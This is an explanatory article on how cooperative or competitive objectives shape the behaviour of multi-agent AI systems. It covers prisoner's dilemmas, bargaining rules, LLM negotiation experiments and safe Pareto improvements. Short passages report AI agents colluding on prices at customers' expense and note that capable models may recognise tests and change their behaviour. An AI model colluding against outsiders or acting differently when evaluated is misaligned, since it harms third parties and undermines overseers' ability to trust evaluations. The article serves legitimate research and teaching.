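# Cooperative and competitive objectives in multi-agent AI systems, and how they affect social behaviour

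## What cooperative and competitive objectives are, and what counts as behaving better

In a multi-agent AI system, several AI agents (programs that choose actions in pursuit of a goal) affect one another's results. The agents may all serve one owner, or each may serve a different person or firm. Their designers decide, on purpose or by default, whether an agent's objective rewards it for other parties' gains, for their losses, or for neither. Economists, game theorists and machine-learning researchers study how this choice affects bargaining, trade and the use of shared resources.

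In December 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, ran a second-hand market among 69 of its employees. Each employee had an LLM agent, a large language model that takes actions towards a goal, usually one set in a written prompt. No human could step in once trading began. One agent offered a worn folding bike for about $75. Another, whose owner had asked it to talk like a cowboy down on his luck, countered with $55, and they agreed on $65. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000, in the version of the market where the goods were actually exchanged.

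The buyer and seller of the bike presumably both preferred the deal to no deal, but every extra dollar on the price went from the buyer to the seller. A buyer's agent that gave weight to the seller's outcome might have paid $75 at once. The seller would call that good behaviour, while the buyer might ask for a different agent. A seller's agent that mainly aimed to do better than the buyer might have let the sale collapse. So it is an open question whether agents that value others' outcomes behave better than agents that consider only their own, and what the difference costs the people they act for. The money at stake is already not trivial. *Project Deal* was a friendly office experiment, but *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) had buyer and seller agents haggle over real consumer products to find out how delegating to them could lose an owner money.

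### The games

Game theorists use "game" for any situation in which each party's result, called its payoff, depends on what the others do. In a zero-sum game, such as chess, one side's gain always equals the other's loss. In a mixed-motive game, the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The bike sale is an example, since both sides want a sale but disagree about the price.

Mixed motives are the normal case. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) cites a classification of the simplest games, with two players and two moves each, into 144 types by how the players rank the outcomes. The overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Machine-learning research has nonetheless given a good deal of attention to games of pure conflict. Dafoe and colleagues estimated that these games accounted for 10–15% of citations to multi-agent work in machine-learning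 and reinforcement-learning papers, compared with 2% in economics papers. One technical reason is that an equilibrium strategy in a two-player zero-sum game guarantees at least a certain payoff against any opponent, so a designer can build a strong player without considering who it will play against. Equilibrium strategies in mixed-motive games don't provide this guarantee.

A social dilemma is a mixed-motive game in which each party gains by defecting, but all do worse if everyone defects than if everyone cooperates. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two agents each choose to cooperate, for example by sharing data as promised, or to defect by withholding it. The first number in each cell is the payoff of the agent that picks the row.

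| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

An agent that cares only about its own payoff gets one more point by defecting, whatever the other agent does (3 instead of 2 if the other cooperates, or 1 instead of 0 if it defects). Mutual defection is therefore the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no agent can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Yet both agents would do better if they both cooperated. Moving from 1, 1 to 2, 2 would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes that cannot be improved in this way. It includes mutual cooperation and the two outcomes in which only one agent defects, because any move away from those two would leave the defector worse off.

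### The weight on others

A single number can express how an agent's objective treats the other party. Let the agent maximise

u = own payoff + w × the other's payoff

where w is the weight on others. At w = 0 the second term disappears and the agent is a pure optimiser: it maximises its own payoff and gives no weight to anyone else's. A positive w makes the objective cooperative and a negative w makes it competitive.

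In the table above, an agent that switches from defecting to cooperating loses 1 and gives the other agent 2, whichever move the other makes. The switch changes u by −1 + 2w, so it raises u only when w is above ½. An agent with w = 0.3 gives some weight to its partner's payoff but still defects, so an agent's objective can't be read directly from its behaviour.

If both agents have w = 1, each maximises the total and the two share one objective, which is how *VS-Bench* (2025), a set of test games for models that handle images and text, defines a cooperative game. If both have w = −1, each maximises its lead over the other, and the dilemma turns into this:

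| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 0, 0 | −3, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, −3 | 0, 0 |

The two payoffs in every cell now sum to zero, as they would in any two-player game after the same change, because one agent's lead is the other's deficit. For these two agents, mutual cooperation is worth no more than mutual defection, although their owners would still collect 2 each from mutual cooperation and 1 each from mutual defection. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a platform for training agents in mixed-motive games, likewise treats the balance of cooperation and competition as a continuous scale from team play to zero-sum play. Its designers expect the interesting behaviour to occur between the two extremes.

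A selfish agent (w = 0) and a competitive agent (w = −1) can behave differently, though people often use the two words interchangeably. The prisoner's dilemma encourages the confusion because both agents defect in it. They make different choices if each can give up 1 of its own payoff to reduce the other's by 2. The selfish agent declines because it would lose 1 and gain nothing. The competitive agent accepts because it counts the other's loss as a gain of 2, which leaves it with a net gain of 1.

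The same difference appears when agents bargain over the bike. In this example, the bike is worth $40 to the seller and $90 to the buyer, and what each gets without a deal, called the disagreement point, is zero. Two pure optimisers can settle at any price between $40 and $90. Two agents with w = −1 cannot find a price that both strictly prefer to walking away, because at $65 neither is ahead and at any other price one of them is behind. A fully cooperative buyer's agent, with w = 1, has no reason to haggle, because the sale creates $50 of value at every price. It would accept even $100, which is $10 more than the bike is worth to the buyer.

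The formula simplifies by assuming that one party's dollar or point is comparable with the other's, and by leaving out objectives that depend on who is ahead, such as a dislike of unequal results. But it does distinguish between properties that deserve separate names. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Tilli separately lists altruism (a readiness to benefit others at a cost to oneself), positional preferences such as spite, and how easily others can exploit the agent.

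### Where cooperation can come from

Suppose two agents both cooperate in the dilemma. At least four different causes could lie behind it.

A designer can build a positive w into the training objective. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, this can be done by adding part of the partner's reward to the agent's own. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, cite experiments in which such built-in motives, including an aversion to inequality, improved cooperation in dilemmas that unfold over time. But they doubt that the approach will extend to agents built independently by private, self-interested developers.

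A prompt can ask an agent to cooperate without changing the trained model. One Anthropic employee wanted his agent to be "thought of as nice and not a haggler", while another told his to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Both instructions concerned bargaining style, and a pure optimiser might adopt either style if it got better results. Neither seems to have mattered much in this market. Anthropic found that aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on the chance of a sale or on what buyers paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but mostly because they had set higher asking prices beforehand. Prompts can also set an agent's goal. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a negotiation game with six agents and five issues in which the experimenters prompt agents to be cooperative, greedy or saboteurs.

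An agent with w = 0 can also learn to cooperate as a strategy. The standard example is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round of a repeated game and then copies the other player's last move. Over ten rounds of the dilemma, two tit-for-tat players earn 20 each. Against a partner that always defects, tit-for-tat loses the first round and then defects too, earning 9 to the partner's 12. An agent that cooperates unconditionally would earn 0 against the same partner, while the partner would earn 30. An agent whose only objective is its own payoff can therefore have good reason to reciprocate, as long as it can't foresee when the game will end.

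Finally, agents may behave better because the rules of the game have changed. A cooperation mechanism is a rule added to a game so that selfish agents do better by cooperating. If one player in the dilemma can commit to cooperating if and only if the other does, the other gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) changes the rules of the board game Diplomacy, in which seven powers fight over "supply centres" and one of them wins. The new version lasts a fixed number of years and has no winner, and each year a player earns points equal to its supply centres minus its military units. Every player still maximises its own points. LLM agents seized fewer centres from one another under the new rules than under the old.

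These causes of good behaviour fail under different conditions. Reciprocity stops working when partners meet only once, a prompt lasts only until a new owner replaces it, and rules need someone to enforce them. A positive w should in principle carry over to new partners and new games, which is the main reason to build it in.

Writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Tilli argues that agents which pursue goals weakly may cooperate in a toy game only because they are bad at playing it. The classic games also appear in language models' training text, and a model may behave differently once it recognises a test. More capable agents are less likely to cooperate through lack of skill, but the games will still be in their training text, and they are probably more likely to recognise a test and change their behaviour.

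### What "better" can mean

Researchers judge agents in these games by several measures, which disagree even about a table with four cells.

| Outcome | Payoffs | Total | Product | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2, 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| One cooperates | 0, 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Welfare is the total or average payoff of the parties one chooses to count. Suppose two defectors get 1 each, while a defector who exploits a cooperator gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Total welfare is then higher when the cooperator is exploited, at 3 against 2. Nash welfare, which Mukobi and colleagues use, multiplies together each party's gain over its disagreement point. If that point is zero, Nash welfare is 0 when the cooperator is exploited and 1 when both defect, so the order reverses. Whether cooperative agents "raise welfare" can therefore depend on which measure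 a researcher uses.

Fairness concerns how the parties divide the gains. Its simplest measure is the gap between payoffs, but this is a poor guide on its own because two players who both defect get equal payoffs. Asking people whether a deal was fair can also miss unequal outcomes. In parallel runs of its market, Anthropic gave some employees a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and others a weaker one, Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. Those who did worse did not notice, and participants rated the two models' deals almost the same, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale from 1 to 7 with 4 as the even point.

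An agent's own payoff is what its owner receives, and a cooperative objective has the most to lose on this measure. Exploitability is how much an agent can lose to a partner that takes advantage of how it plays. In the dilemma, an unconditional cooperator can fall from 2 to 0, while no partner can push a defector below 1. High welfare and high exploitability often go together, because the quickest way to a good joint result is to stop protecting oneself against the other players. Mukobi and colleagues tested agents that ran on 2023 models such as GPT-4, and most reached high welfare by disarming together. When the researchers added players designed to take advantage of this, the same agents proved highly exploitable.

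These weaknesses stay hidden when an agent plays only against copies of itself, so researchers are interested in cross-play, which tests agents with partners they were not trained or designed with. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest based on cross-play. Entrants wrote the code around a language model without knowing which situations or partners their agent would meet. In "resident" tests, copies of the agent formed the majority in a group with a few strangers, and in "visitor" tests, the agent joined a group that had its own habits. The five best agents then played one another. Some did moderately well at haggling but much worse where cooperation required persuading others or enforcing a norm.

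The contest organisers chose only situations in which an agent does well by finding mutual gains, so entrants risked little by leaning towards cooperation. Leaning that way is riskier in real work. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) counts it as a failure if an agent that manages advertising campaigns refuses to coordinate with a partner team, and also if it neglects its own targets to take on the partner's work.

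Harm to third parties is the measure that can't be read from the payoff table, because the table lists only the players' payoffs. When two sellers' agents stop undercutting each other, their payoffs rise from 1, 1 to 2, 2. Their welfare, fairness and own payoffs all look excellent, but their customers pay higher prices.

### Cooperative AI and the three ways to fail

Most recent work on these questions builds on Cooperative AI, a research programme that Dafoe and colleagues set out in 2020. They defined it as research that helps individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare, and organised it around four capabilities. Understanding means predicting what others will do and knowing what they want. Communication lets agents settle on one good outcome when there are several, though it is less useful when interests conflict and each side has a reason to mislead. Commitment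 makes promises credible. Institutions are the norms, contracts and reputation systems that change agents' incentives.

That list deliberately omits changing agents' objectives, because the programme takes their fundamental preferences as given. It treats making a machine want what its owner wants as a "vertical" problem that belongs to AI alignment research, while Cooperative AI deals with the "horizontal" problem between parties who each have a claim to be heard. In the terms used above, Cooperative AI leaves w unchanged and tries to make agents more skilful and their surroundings more favourable to cooperation. Raising w is a separate approach, and either could succeed without the other.

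Dafoe and colleagues acknowledged that agents can cooperate at the expense of those they leave out. The skills that help an agent keep a promise or read a partner also help it make a threat or find a weak spot, and cooperation itself often depends on the power to punish. They still proposed that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill do good on balance. They argued that cooperation benefits those who take part by definition, that gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out when everyone has them, and that larger cooperative groups seem to have fared better through history than small predatory ones. The argument depends heavily on the gains being widely shared. In the office market, owners with the better model did better at the expense of the rest, which suggests that skill may spread unevenly.

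Hammond and colleagues sorted the ways multi-agent systems can fail by whether the agents have the same goals and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

Miscoordination happens when agents with the same goal cannot fit their actions together. To demonstrate this, the researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American rule that drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on the Indian rule that they pull over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for untrained copies. Both models had the goal of letting the ambulance through, so increasing w would not have helped. Hammond and colleagues expect such problems to ease as agents get better at communicating, but *CooperBench* (January 2026) found that coding agents working together still did much worse than a single agent with the same total workload.

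Conflict, in their usage, is any outcome of a mixed-motive game that falls short of the Pareto frontier, including wars, lawsuits, and mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma. This is the failure that a cooperative objective addresses most directly. Aligning each agent well with its owner does not prevent it, because if the owners' interests clash, their agents' interests will too. The definition has a gap, though, because it excludes the outcome in which one agent cooperates and the other exploits it. That outcome lies on the frontier, however badly the cooperator's owner has fared.

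Collusion is cooperation among some agents at the expense of outsiders or against the wishes of those they work for. Hammond and colleagues give the example of pricing software at German petrol stations, whose adoption raised margins by 28% where two stations shared a market. Pure optimisers can collude without a cooperative objective, since they can learn that high prices are profitable. But a positive w that covers only the other sellers makes collusion more attractive. Giving weight to drivers as well would make it less attractive, so a designer who builds in concern for others has to decide which others it covers.

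## Bargaining theory: how agents that all want a deal can still fail to reach one

Giving an agent a positive weight on others' payoffs makes it want a good joint result, but there are usually several. In most bargains, both parties prefer many possible deals to no deal, but they rank those deals differently. Two well-meaning agents can each hold out for a different reasonable deal and end up with none. Bargaining theory, which began with a 1950 paper by the mathematician John Nash, studies which deal would be fair and which, if any, rational bargainers would reach.

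### Four rules for dividing a gain

Suppose two agents have to agree on how to split 100 hours on a computing cluster, and neither gets any hours if they can't. Each hour is worth 1 to agent 1 and ½ to agent 2, so if agent 1 takes x hours and agent 2 takes the rest, their payoffs are x and (100 − x)/2.

Under the Nash bargaining solution, they choose the deal with the highest Nash welfare:

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

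where u is an agent's payoff from the deal and d is its payoff without one. Here the product is x(100 − x)/2, which peaks at x = 50, so agent 1 gets 50 and agent 2 gets 25.

Nash derived this formula from four axioms. The rule should pick a deal on the Pareto frontier. It should be impartial, so that swapping the agents' names only swaps their payoffs. It should not depend on units, so the hours should still split 50–50 if agent 2's payoffs are recorded in units half as large. And removing deals that the rule would not have chosen anyway should leave its choice unchanged, a property economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. Nash showed that only his rule satisfies all four axioms, provided the agents can also agree on lotteries between deals.

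Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky dropped the last axiom in 1975. Their rule gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could get. Agent 1 could get 100 and agent 2 could get 50, so each gets half its maximum, which matches Nash's result. The two rules give different results if a cap limits agent 1 to 60 hours. Agent 1 still gets 50 hours under the Nash rule but only 37.5 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, even though neither rule would have given it more than 60 without the cap. In exchange, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule guarantees, as the Nash rule does not, that an agent never loses when its own prospects improve and the most the other could get stays the same.

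The egalitarian rule equalises the two gains, and the utilitarian rule maximises their sum.

| Rule | Payoffs if both get 0 without a deal | Payoffs if agent 1 gets 20 without a deal |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 50, 25 | 60, 20 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 50, 25 | 60, 20 |
| Egalitarian | 33.3, 33.3 | 46.7, 26.7 |
| Utilitarian | 100, 0 | 100, 0 |

Under the Nash rule, agent 1 gains 10 from a fallback that it never uses. It could gain the same 10 by credibly threatening to leave agent 2 at −10 if the talks fail. So an agent that follows the Nash rule is impartial, but it rewards partners who prepare to walk out or do harm. The utilitarian rule ignores fallbacks, and agent 2 has no reason to sign a deal that gives it nothing. The utilitarian and egalitarian rules also require the parties to compare how much an hour is worth to each owner, which two competing firms may find hard to do.

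All four rules are impartial and select outcomes on the Pareto frontier. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, treat those two properties as relatively uncontroversial. The rules differ in their other properties, and each lacks at least one that somebody has thought worth having. A designer who prefers one rule is therefore not making a mistake that more information could correct.

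An agent with w = 1 follows the utilitarian rule. If both agents have w = 1, they agree at once, and agent 2's owner gets no computing time. Most owners would choose a less self-sacrificing rule, but not necessarily the same one. Suppose agent 1 follows the Nash rule and claims 50 hours, while agent 2 follows the egalitarian rule and claims 66.7. Their claims total 116.7 hours when only 100 are available, and if neither gives way, both get nothing. If the rules were swapped, agent 1 would claim 33.3 hours and agent 2 would claim 50, leaving 16.7 hours unclaimed. The mismatch is harmful when each agent follows the rule that favours its own side, which is the more likely case if owners choose the rules.

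### The price of toughness

An agent can also insist on a larger share even when no principle justifies it. Suppose two agents divide 100, and each is either tough or soft.

| | Other is tough | Other is soft |
|---|---|---|
| **Tough** | 0, 0 | 60, 40 |
| **Soft** | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |

A tough agent does well against a soft partner but gets nothing against another tough one. If a share p of the population is tough, a tough agent averages 60(1 − p) and a soft agent averages 50 − 10p. These averages are equal when p is 20%. Soft agents earn more when p is higher than that, which gives owners a reason to switch to them, and tough agents earn more when it is lower. At the stable mix, 4% of encounters are between two tough agents, who lose the whole 100, so everyone averages 48 instead of the 50 they would earn if all agents were soft.

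If every agent gives its partner's payoff a weight w, the same calculation puts the share of tough agents at (1 − w) / (5(1 + w)). With w = ½, the share falls to 6.7% and owners average 49.8. With w = −½, it rises to 60% and they average 32. At w = −⅔, every agent is tough and nobody earns anything. In this game, making selfish agents cooperative raises owners' average earnings slightly, while making them competitive lowers those earnings a lot.

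At the 20% mix, an owner loses nothing by using a soft agent, since soft and tough agents both average 48. That changes once agents can tell which type they face. An agent known to be soft will meet only tough demands and earn 40, while one known to be incapable of backing down will earn 60. Each side therefore wants to be the first to commit to a tough demand, but if both commit before checking on the other, both get zero.

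### Private information and unavoidable failures

In theory, agents that know each other's payoffs should have little trouble agreeing on an ordinary sale. The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1982 that if two rational bargainers take turns making offers, and delay makes a deal worth less to both, they settle immediately and the more patient one gets a larger share. But real buyers and sellers usually don't know how much the other side values the deal.

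In the earlier example, the second-hand bike is worth $40 to the seller, whose agent knows only that the buyer's value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. The agent makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer. A selfish agent maximises its expected profit, which is proportional to (price − 40) × (100 − price), so it asks for $70. A buyer who values the bike at $60 then walks away, although any price between $40 and $60 would have suited both sides. Half of all worthwhile sales fail in this way, even though neither side has made an error.

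If the seller's agent gives weight to the buyer's gain, it lowers its price:

| Weight on the buyer | Price | Chance of a sale | Seller's average gain | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $70 | 30% | $9 | $4.50 |
| ½ | $60 | 40% | $8 | $8 |
| 1 | $40 | 60% | $0 | $18 |

Moving from w = 0 to w = ½ costs the owner $1 and gives buyers $3.50. Moving on to w = 1 costs the owner another $8 and gives buyers another $10. The first step costs the owner little because it starts at $70, the peak of the seller's profit curve, where the curve is flat.

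A different procedure might lose fewer sales, but Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that none can save them all. Their theorem concerns one buyer and one seller of a single indivisible item. Each knows its own value for the item and regards the other's as an independent draw from a continuous range, with every part of the range possible. The two ranges overlap, so nobody can be sure beforehand whether a trade is worthwhile. Both traders are risk-neutral and care only about their own payoff. Under these conditions no procedure can do all of the following:

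- make honesty each trader's best choice when the other is honest
- leave no trader expecting to lose by taking part
- run without a subsidy from outside
- produce a trade exactly when the buyer values the item more than the seller does

The result covers haggling as well as formal auctions, because theorists can translate the equilibrium of any haggling procedure into one with honest reports.

A buyer whose stated value affects what it pays will understate that value. To prevent this, a broker could charge the buyer the seller's stated value and pay the seller the buyer's. If the seller values the item at $40 and the buyer values it at $90, the broker collects $40, pays out $90, and loses $50. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that every procedure with the other three properties runs some deficit on average. Without a subsidy, traders misstate their values in their own favour, and some deals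 that would benefit both sides fail.

The problem depends on both the range of possible values and the agents' selfishness. If the seller's value is certain to lie between $20 and $50 and the buyer's between $60 and $100, a fixed price of $55 always works. Two agents with w = 1 could also tell each other their values, since the price doesn't change their total payoff. But a selfish agent would claim to have w = 1 to hear the other's value first, so both sides would need some way to verify each other's objectives.

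The theorem implies that a failed deal in a test is not, by itself, a sign that the agents are spiteful or incompetent. A high rate of agreement doesn't refute the theory either. In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2024), agents built on an early Gemini model traded about 92% of the time, above a ceiling of about 74% from related theoretical models. The researchers noted that no existing theoretical model matched their setting exactly, and the agents may have bluffed less than traders in the theory would.

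### Trained agents with different ideas of fairness

Stastny and colleagues studied what they call normative disagreement, in which the parties know each other's payoffs but disagree about fairness. They had in mind two companies that train negotiating agents separately and deploy them without first agreeing on a rule.

Their simplest example is a version of the game Bach or Stravinsky, in which two players want to attend the same concert but prefer different composers.

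| | Other picks Bach | Other picks Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Meeting at Bach has the larger total, 5 against 4, so the utilitarian rule selects it. Meeting at Stravinsky is better for the worse-off player, so the egalitarian rule selects that. Tossing a shared coin gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, whose product of 4.5 is the highest available, so the Nash rule selects the coin. Reasonable people can differ over which rule to use because the payoffs are asymmetric. If they were 3, 2 and 2, 3 instead, every impartial rule would accept the coin. Even with asymmetric payoffs, impartial rules can agree on some choices. For example, none of them favours payoffs of 1, 11 over payoffs of 15, 10.

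The researchers trained agents with two learning methods known to produce cooperation. In Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), an agent takes into account how a change in its strategy will affect what its partner learns next. The designer doesn't specify a fairness rule. The other method extends tit-for-tat to games with many steps. An agent learns one way of playing that maximises a chosen measure of welfare and another that punishes its partner, and it switches to punishment when it detects defection. As the welfare measure, the researchers used either the total payoff or the total payoff minus a penalty for inequality.

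They tested the methods in four games. The repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game are social dilemmas with one obvious form of cooperation. In the Coin Game, a player earns 1 for picking up any coin, but the other player loses 2 if the coin is their colour. The other two games, a repeated version of the concert game above and a new coin game, are asymmetric bargaining games. In the new coin game, the players can collect some coins only together. Always collecting these shared coins gives the highest total payoff but favours one player, so a rule that takes inequality into account sometimes lets the disadvantaged player take a coin alone.

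In the social dilemmas, separately trained agents generally cooperated when paired. In the bargaining games, they did slightly worse with unfamiliar partners that followed the same rule, and much worse with those that followed a different one. LOLA agents had this trouble too, though they had been given no rule. In the concert game, agents from different training runs had settled on different concerts, so they failed to meet. In the new coin game, the tit-for-tat agents sometimes mistook a partner's attempt at fairness for defection and punished it.

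As a remedy, the researchers gave the tit-for-tat agent a list of acceptable rules instead of a single one. Before punishing its partner, the agent checks whether the partner is following another rule on the list. If so, the agent picks again from the list. The researchers call such agents norm-adaptive. In the concert game, coordination failed only when the two agents' lists had no rule in common.

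The scores for the new coin game run from 0 for failed cooperation to 1 for the best result under either rule. Two utilitarian agents scored 0.82. A utilitarian agent in the first player's seat, facing an inequality-averse agent, scored 0.12. Making the second agent flexible raised this to 0.69, and making the first one flexible raised it to 0.91. When the two rigid agents exchanged rules, they scored 0.92, probably because, as in the cluster example, each agent's rule then required less than its partner was willing to give.

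Stastny and colleagues presented these small experiments at two workshops of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The agents knew each other's rewards, which real negotiators seldom do, and chose between two hand-written rules. The researchers also discarded training runs that settled on the wrong outcome or never learned to collect coins. LLM agents can discuss which rule to use, but talking won't produce agreement if each side knows which rule favours it.

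### Must a flexible agent be exploitable?

Flexibility can leave a player worse off. In the concert game, a player who prefers Bach but will accept either rule ends up at Stravinsky whenever the other player insists on it, and gets a payoff of 2 instead of 4. Stastny and colleagues argue that this trade-off is fundamental: the more widely an agent can cooperate with partners who follow other rules, the more those partners can exploit it.

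Part of their mathematical argument is too strong, and a small game contradicts it. They take two rules, each of which leads to an equilibrium when both players follow it, and claim that a player whose partner follows the other rule can get no more than the lower of that player's two equilibrium payoffs.

| | Other plays A | Other plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2, 6 | 3, 1 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 4, 3 |

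Both playing A is an equilibrium with the highest total payoff, and both playing B is an equilibrium that is better for the worse-off player. If the row player plays A while the other plays B, the row player gets 3, which is more than the 2 it gets when both play A. The equilibrium at B only requires that the row player can't get more by switching to A than the 4 it gets when both play B.

A simpler argument supports the same practical conclusion. If an agent will accept deal A with partners who insist on A, and deal B with partners who insist on B, then a partner that knows this will insist on whichever deal it prefers. This holds in any game where the two sides rank the acceptable deals differently.

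But a flexible agent can't be pushed below the worst deal on its list, and its owner decides what goes on the list. The player who ends up at Stravinsky is worse off than at Bach, but still gets 2, whereas two rigid players would get nothing. The partner also has to know that the agent is flexible to exploit it.

An agent can remove the incentive to exploit it by sometimes refusing unfair demands. In the tough–soft game, suppose a soft agent accepts the 60–40 demand only five times in six. A tough partner then averages 50, no more than it would get by being soft. The soft agent's average against tough partners drops from 40 to 33.3, because one deal in six fails. The designer sets how often the agent refuses, and a higher rate gives more protection but less cooperation. The method works only if the agent can tell an unfair demand from one that is fair under a different rule, which the tit-for-tat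 agents failed to do.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Letting agents bargain as hard as before, but making a breakdown less harmful, might avoid the trade-off. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, define a safe Pareto improvement as a change to the agents' instructions that is certain to leave every owner at least as well off as under the default instructions. The owners don't need to predict how their agents would have played.

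In their example, two countries both want an oil-rich desert and each appoints a representative to decide what to do. By default both raise armies, because an unarmed country invites invasion, and the representatives face this choice:

| | Other demands | Other refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **Demand** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both demand the desert, there is a war. The countries can instead tell their representatives to leave the armies at home and to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were as bad as war, though it actually gives each country 1. The representatives still act on the payoffs in the table above, so they should play as before, but a clash no longer hurts anyone. In the symmetric equilibrium, where each demands with probability ¼, a country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1.

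The pretence is essential because if the representatives knew that a clash was worth 1, both would always demand. A country that had expected to get 2 because its rival would back down would then refuse the arrangement. With the pretence in place, that country still gets its 2. The improvement comes from giving the agents an objective that differs from their owners', even though it gives no weight to the other side's interests.

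The argument assumes that the representatives never choose an option that is worse than another, whatever the other representative does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. An LLM agent might violate the second assumption, since the wording of a game can affect what it does. Each instruction must also be binding, visible to the other side and conditional on a matching instruction, so some form of enforceable contract is usually necessary. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) tries to relax this requirement by using promises that the parties can check only afterwards. The idea also extends beyond delegation. With the methods in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025), someone designing a market or a contest can sometimes establish that one set of rules is better than another without predicting how people will play under either.

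*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) applies the approach to programs that can read each other's code. Each program has a default plan. If the defaults clash, the programs compare the fallback deals they would accept and adopt one acceptable to both. Suppose two scheduling assistants each demand its owner's favourite time. They can fall back on a third slot that neither owner likes much but both prefer to no meeting.

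DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, if players are sure their partners won't punish them for being willing to renegotiate, each does at least as well by accepting fallbacks down to its own worst payoff on the Pareto frontier. In the concert game, this would guarantee the players 2 and 1 instead of 0 and 0. Some flexibility is therefore safe, but how much it helps depends on the game. In the cluster example, the frontier runs from 0, 50 to 100, 0, so each agent's worst payoff on it is zero and neither is guaranteed anything more. They also show that their assumptions don't support a stronger guarantee.

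The proof takes the players' beliefs about their partners as given, but making conflict less damaging could change how those partners behave. In the tough–soft game, if the guarantee gives two tough agents 40 each instead of nothing, toughness never does worse than softness and sometimes does better. A population could drift towards toughness until everyone averages 40, below the 48 they averaged when clashes left both agents with nothing. Oesterheld and Conitzer's pretence avoids this because their representatives still treat a clash as a disaster.

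In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. They found that allowing side payments substantially increased both how often safe improvements existed and how much they were worth. They also describe a scheme involving an outsider, using a version of Chicken in which a crash gives each driver −9 and every other outcome gives the two a combined payoff of 6. The drivers first play the game on paper. If the result is a crash, they act out a safe outcome instead and pay the outsider 24, which leaves each of them at −9, the same as in a crash. The outsider pays in advance for the right to receive the 24. If each driver dares with probability 1/6, that right is worth ⅔, which the drivers keep whatever happens.

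A game can have many safe improvements, and the parties may prefer different ones, so they have to bargain over which to adopt. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that payments tended to make this second bargain harder, because money lets the parties divide the gain in more ways. Agents with different rules for dividing a gain can also disagree here, but if they do, they play the original game.

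## Game theory: when caring about others survives competition

Bargaining theory takes the agents' objectives as given, but owners can change them. An owner whose agent earns less than other people's agents has a reason to replace it, so objectives that earn more will tend to stay in use. Game theorists study this process as a form of natural selection.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a caring agent with w above ½ cooperates whatever its partner does. When it meets a pure optimiser, it earns 0 and the pure optimiser earns 3.

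### What selection does to altruists

Suppose a share x of a large population are altruists with w above ½, the rest are pure optimisers, and agents meet in random pairs. An altruist earns 2 from another altruist and 0 from a pure optimiser, so it averages 2x. A pure optimiser earns 3 from an altruist and 1 from another pure optimiser, so it averages 1 + 2x. Altruists therefore average 1 less than pure optimisers, whatever the value of x.

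Replicator dynamics, a model in which strategies that earn more than average grow in number, turns this gap into a forecast. The altruists' share changes at the rate

x(1 − x) × (altruists' average payoff − pure optimisers' average payoff)

The last bracket is −1 here, so the share falls from any starting point. As it falls from 99% to 1%, the population's average payoff drops from 1.99 to 1.01. Each owner who switches to a pure optimiser gains 1, but together the switches reduce the average payoff by almost half.

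Altruists can survive if they meet each other more often than they would by chance. Let each agent meet its own type with probability r, and a random member of the population otherwise. Altruists then average 2r + 2(1 − r)x, and pure optimisers average 1 + 2(1 − r)x. The difference is 2r − 1, so altruists win when r is above ½ and lose when it is below, again at any share x. The biologist William Hamilton found a similar condition in the 1960s for animals that help their relatives.

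For r to be positive, altruists have to meet altruists more often than pure optimisers do, for example because a firm's agents mostly trade with one another. A model's popularity alone doesn't achieve this. If 80% of the agents in a market run on the same altruistic model and agents meet at random, altruists and pure optimisers both meet an altruist 80% of the time.

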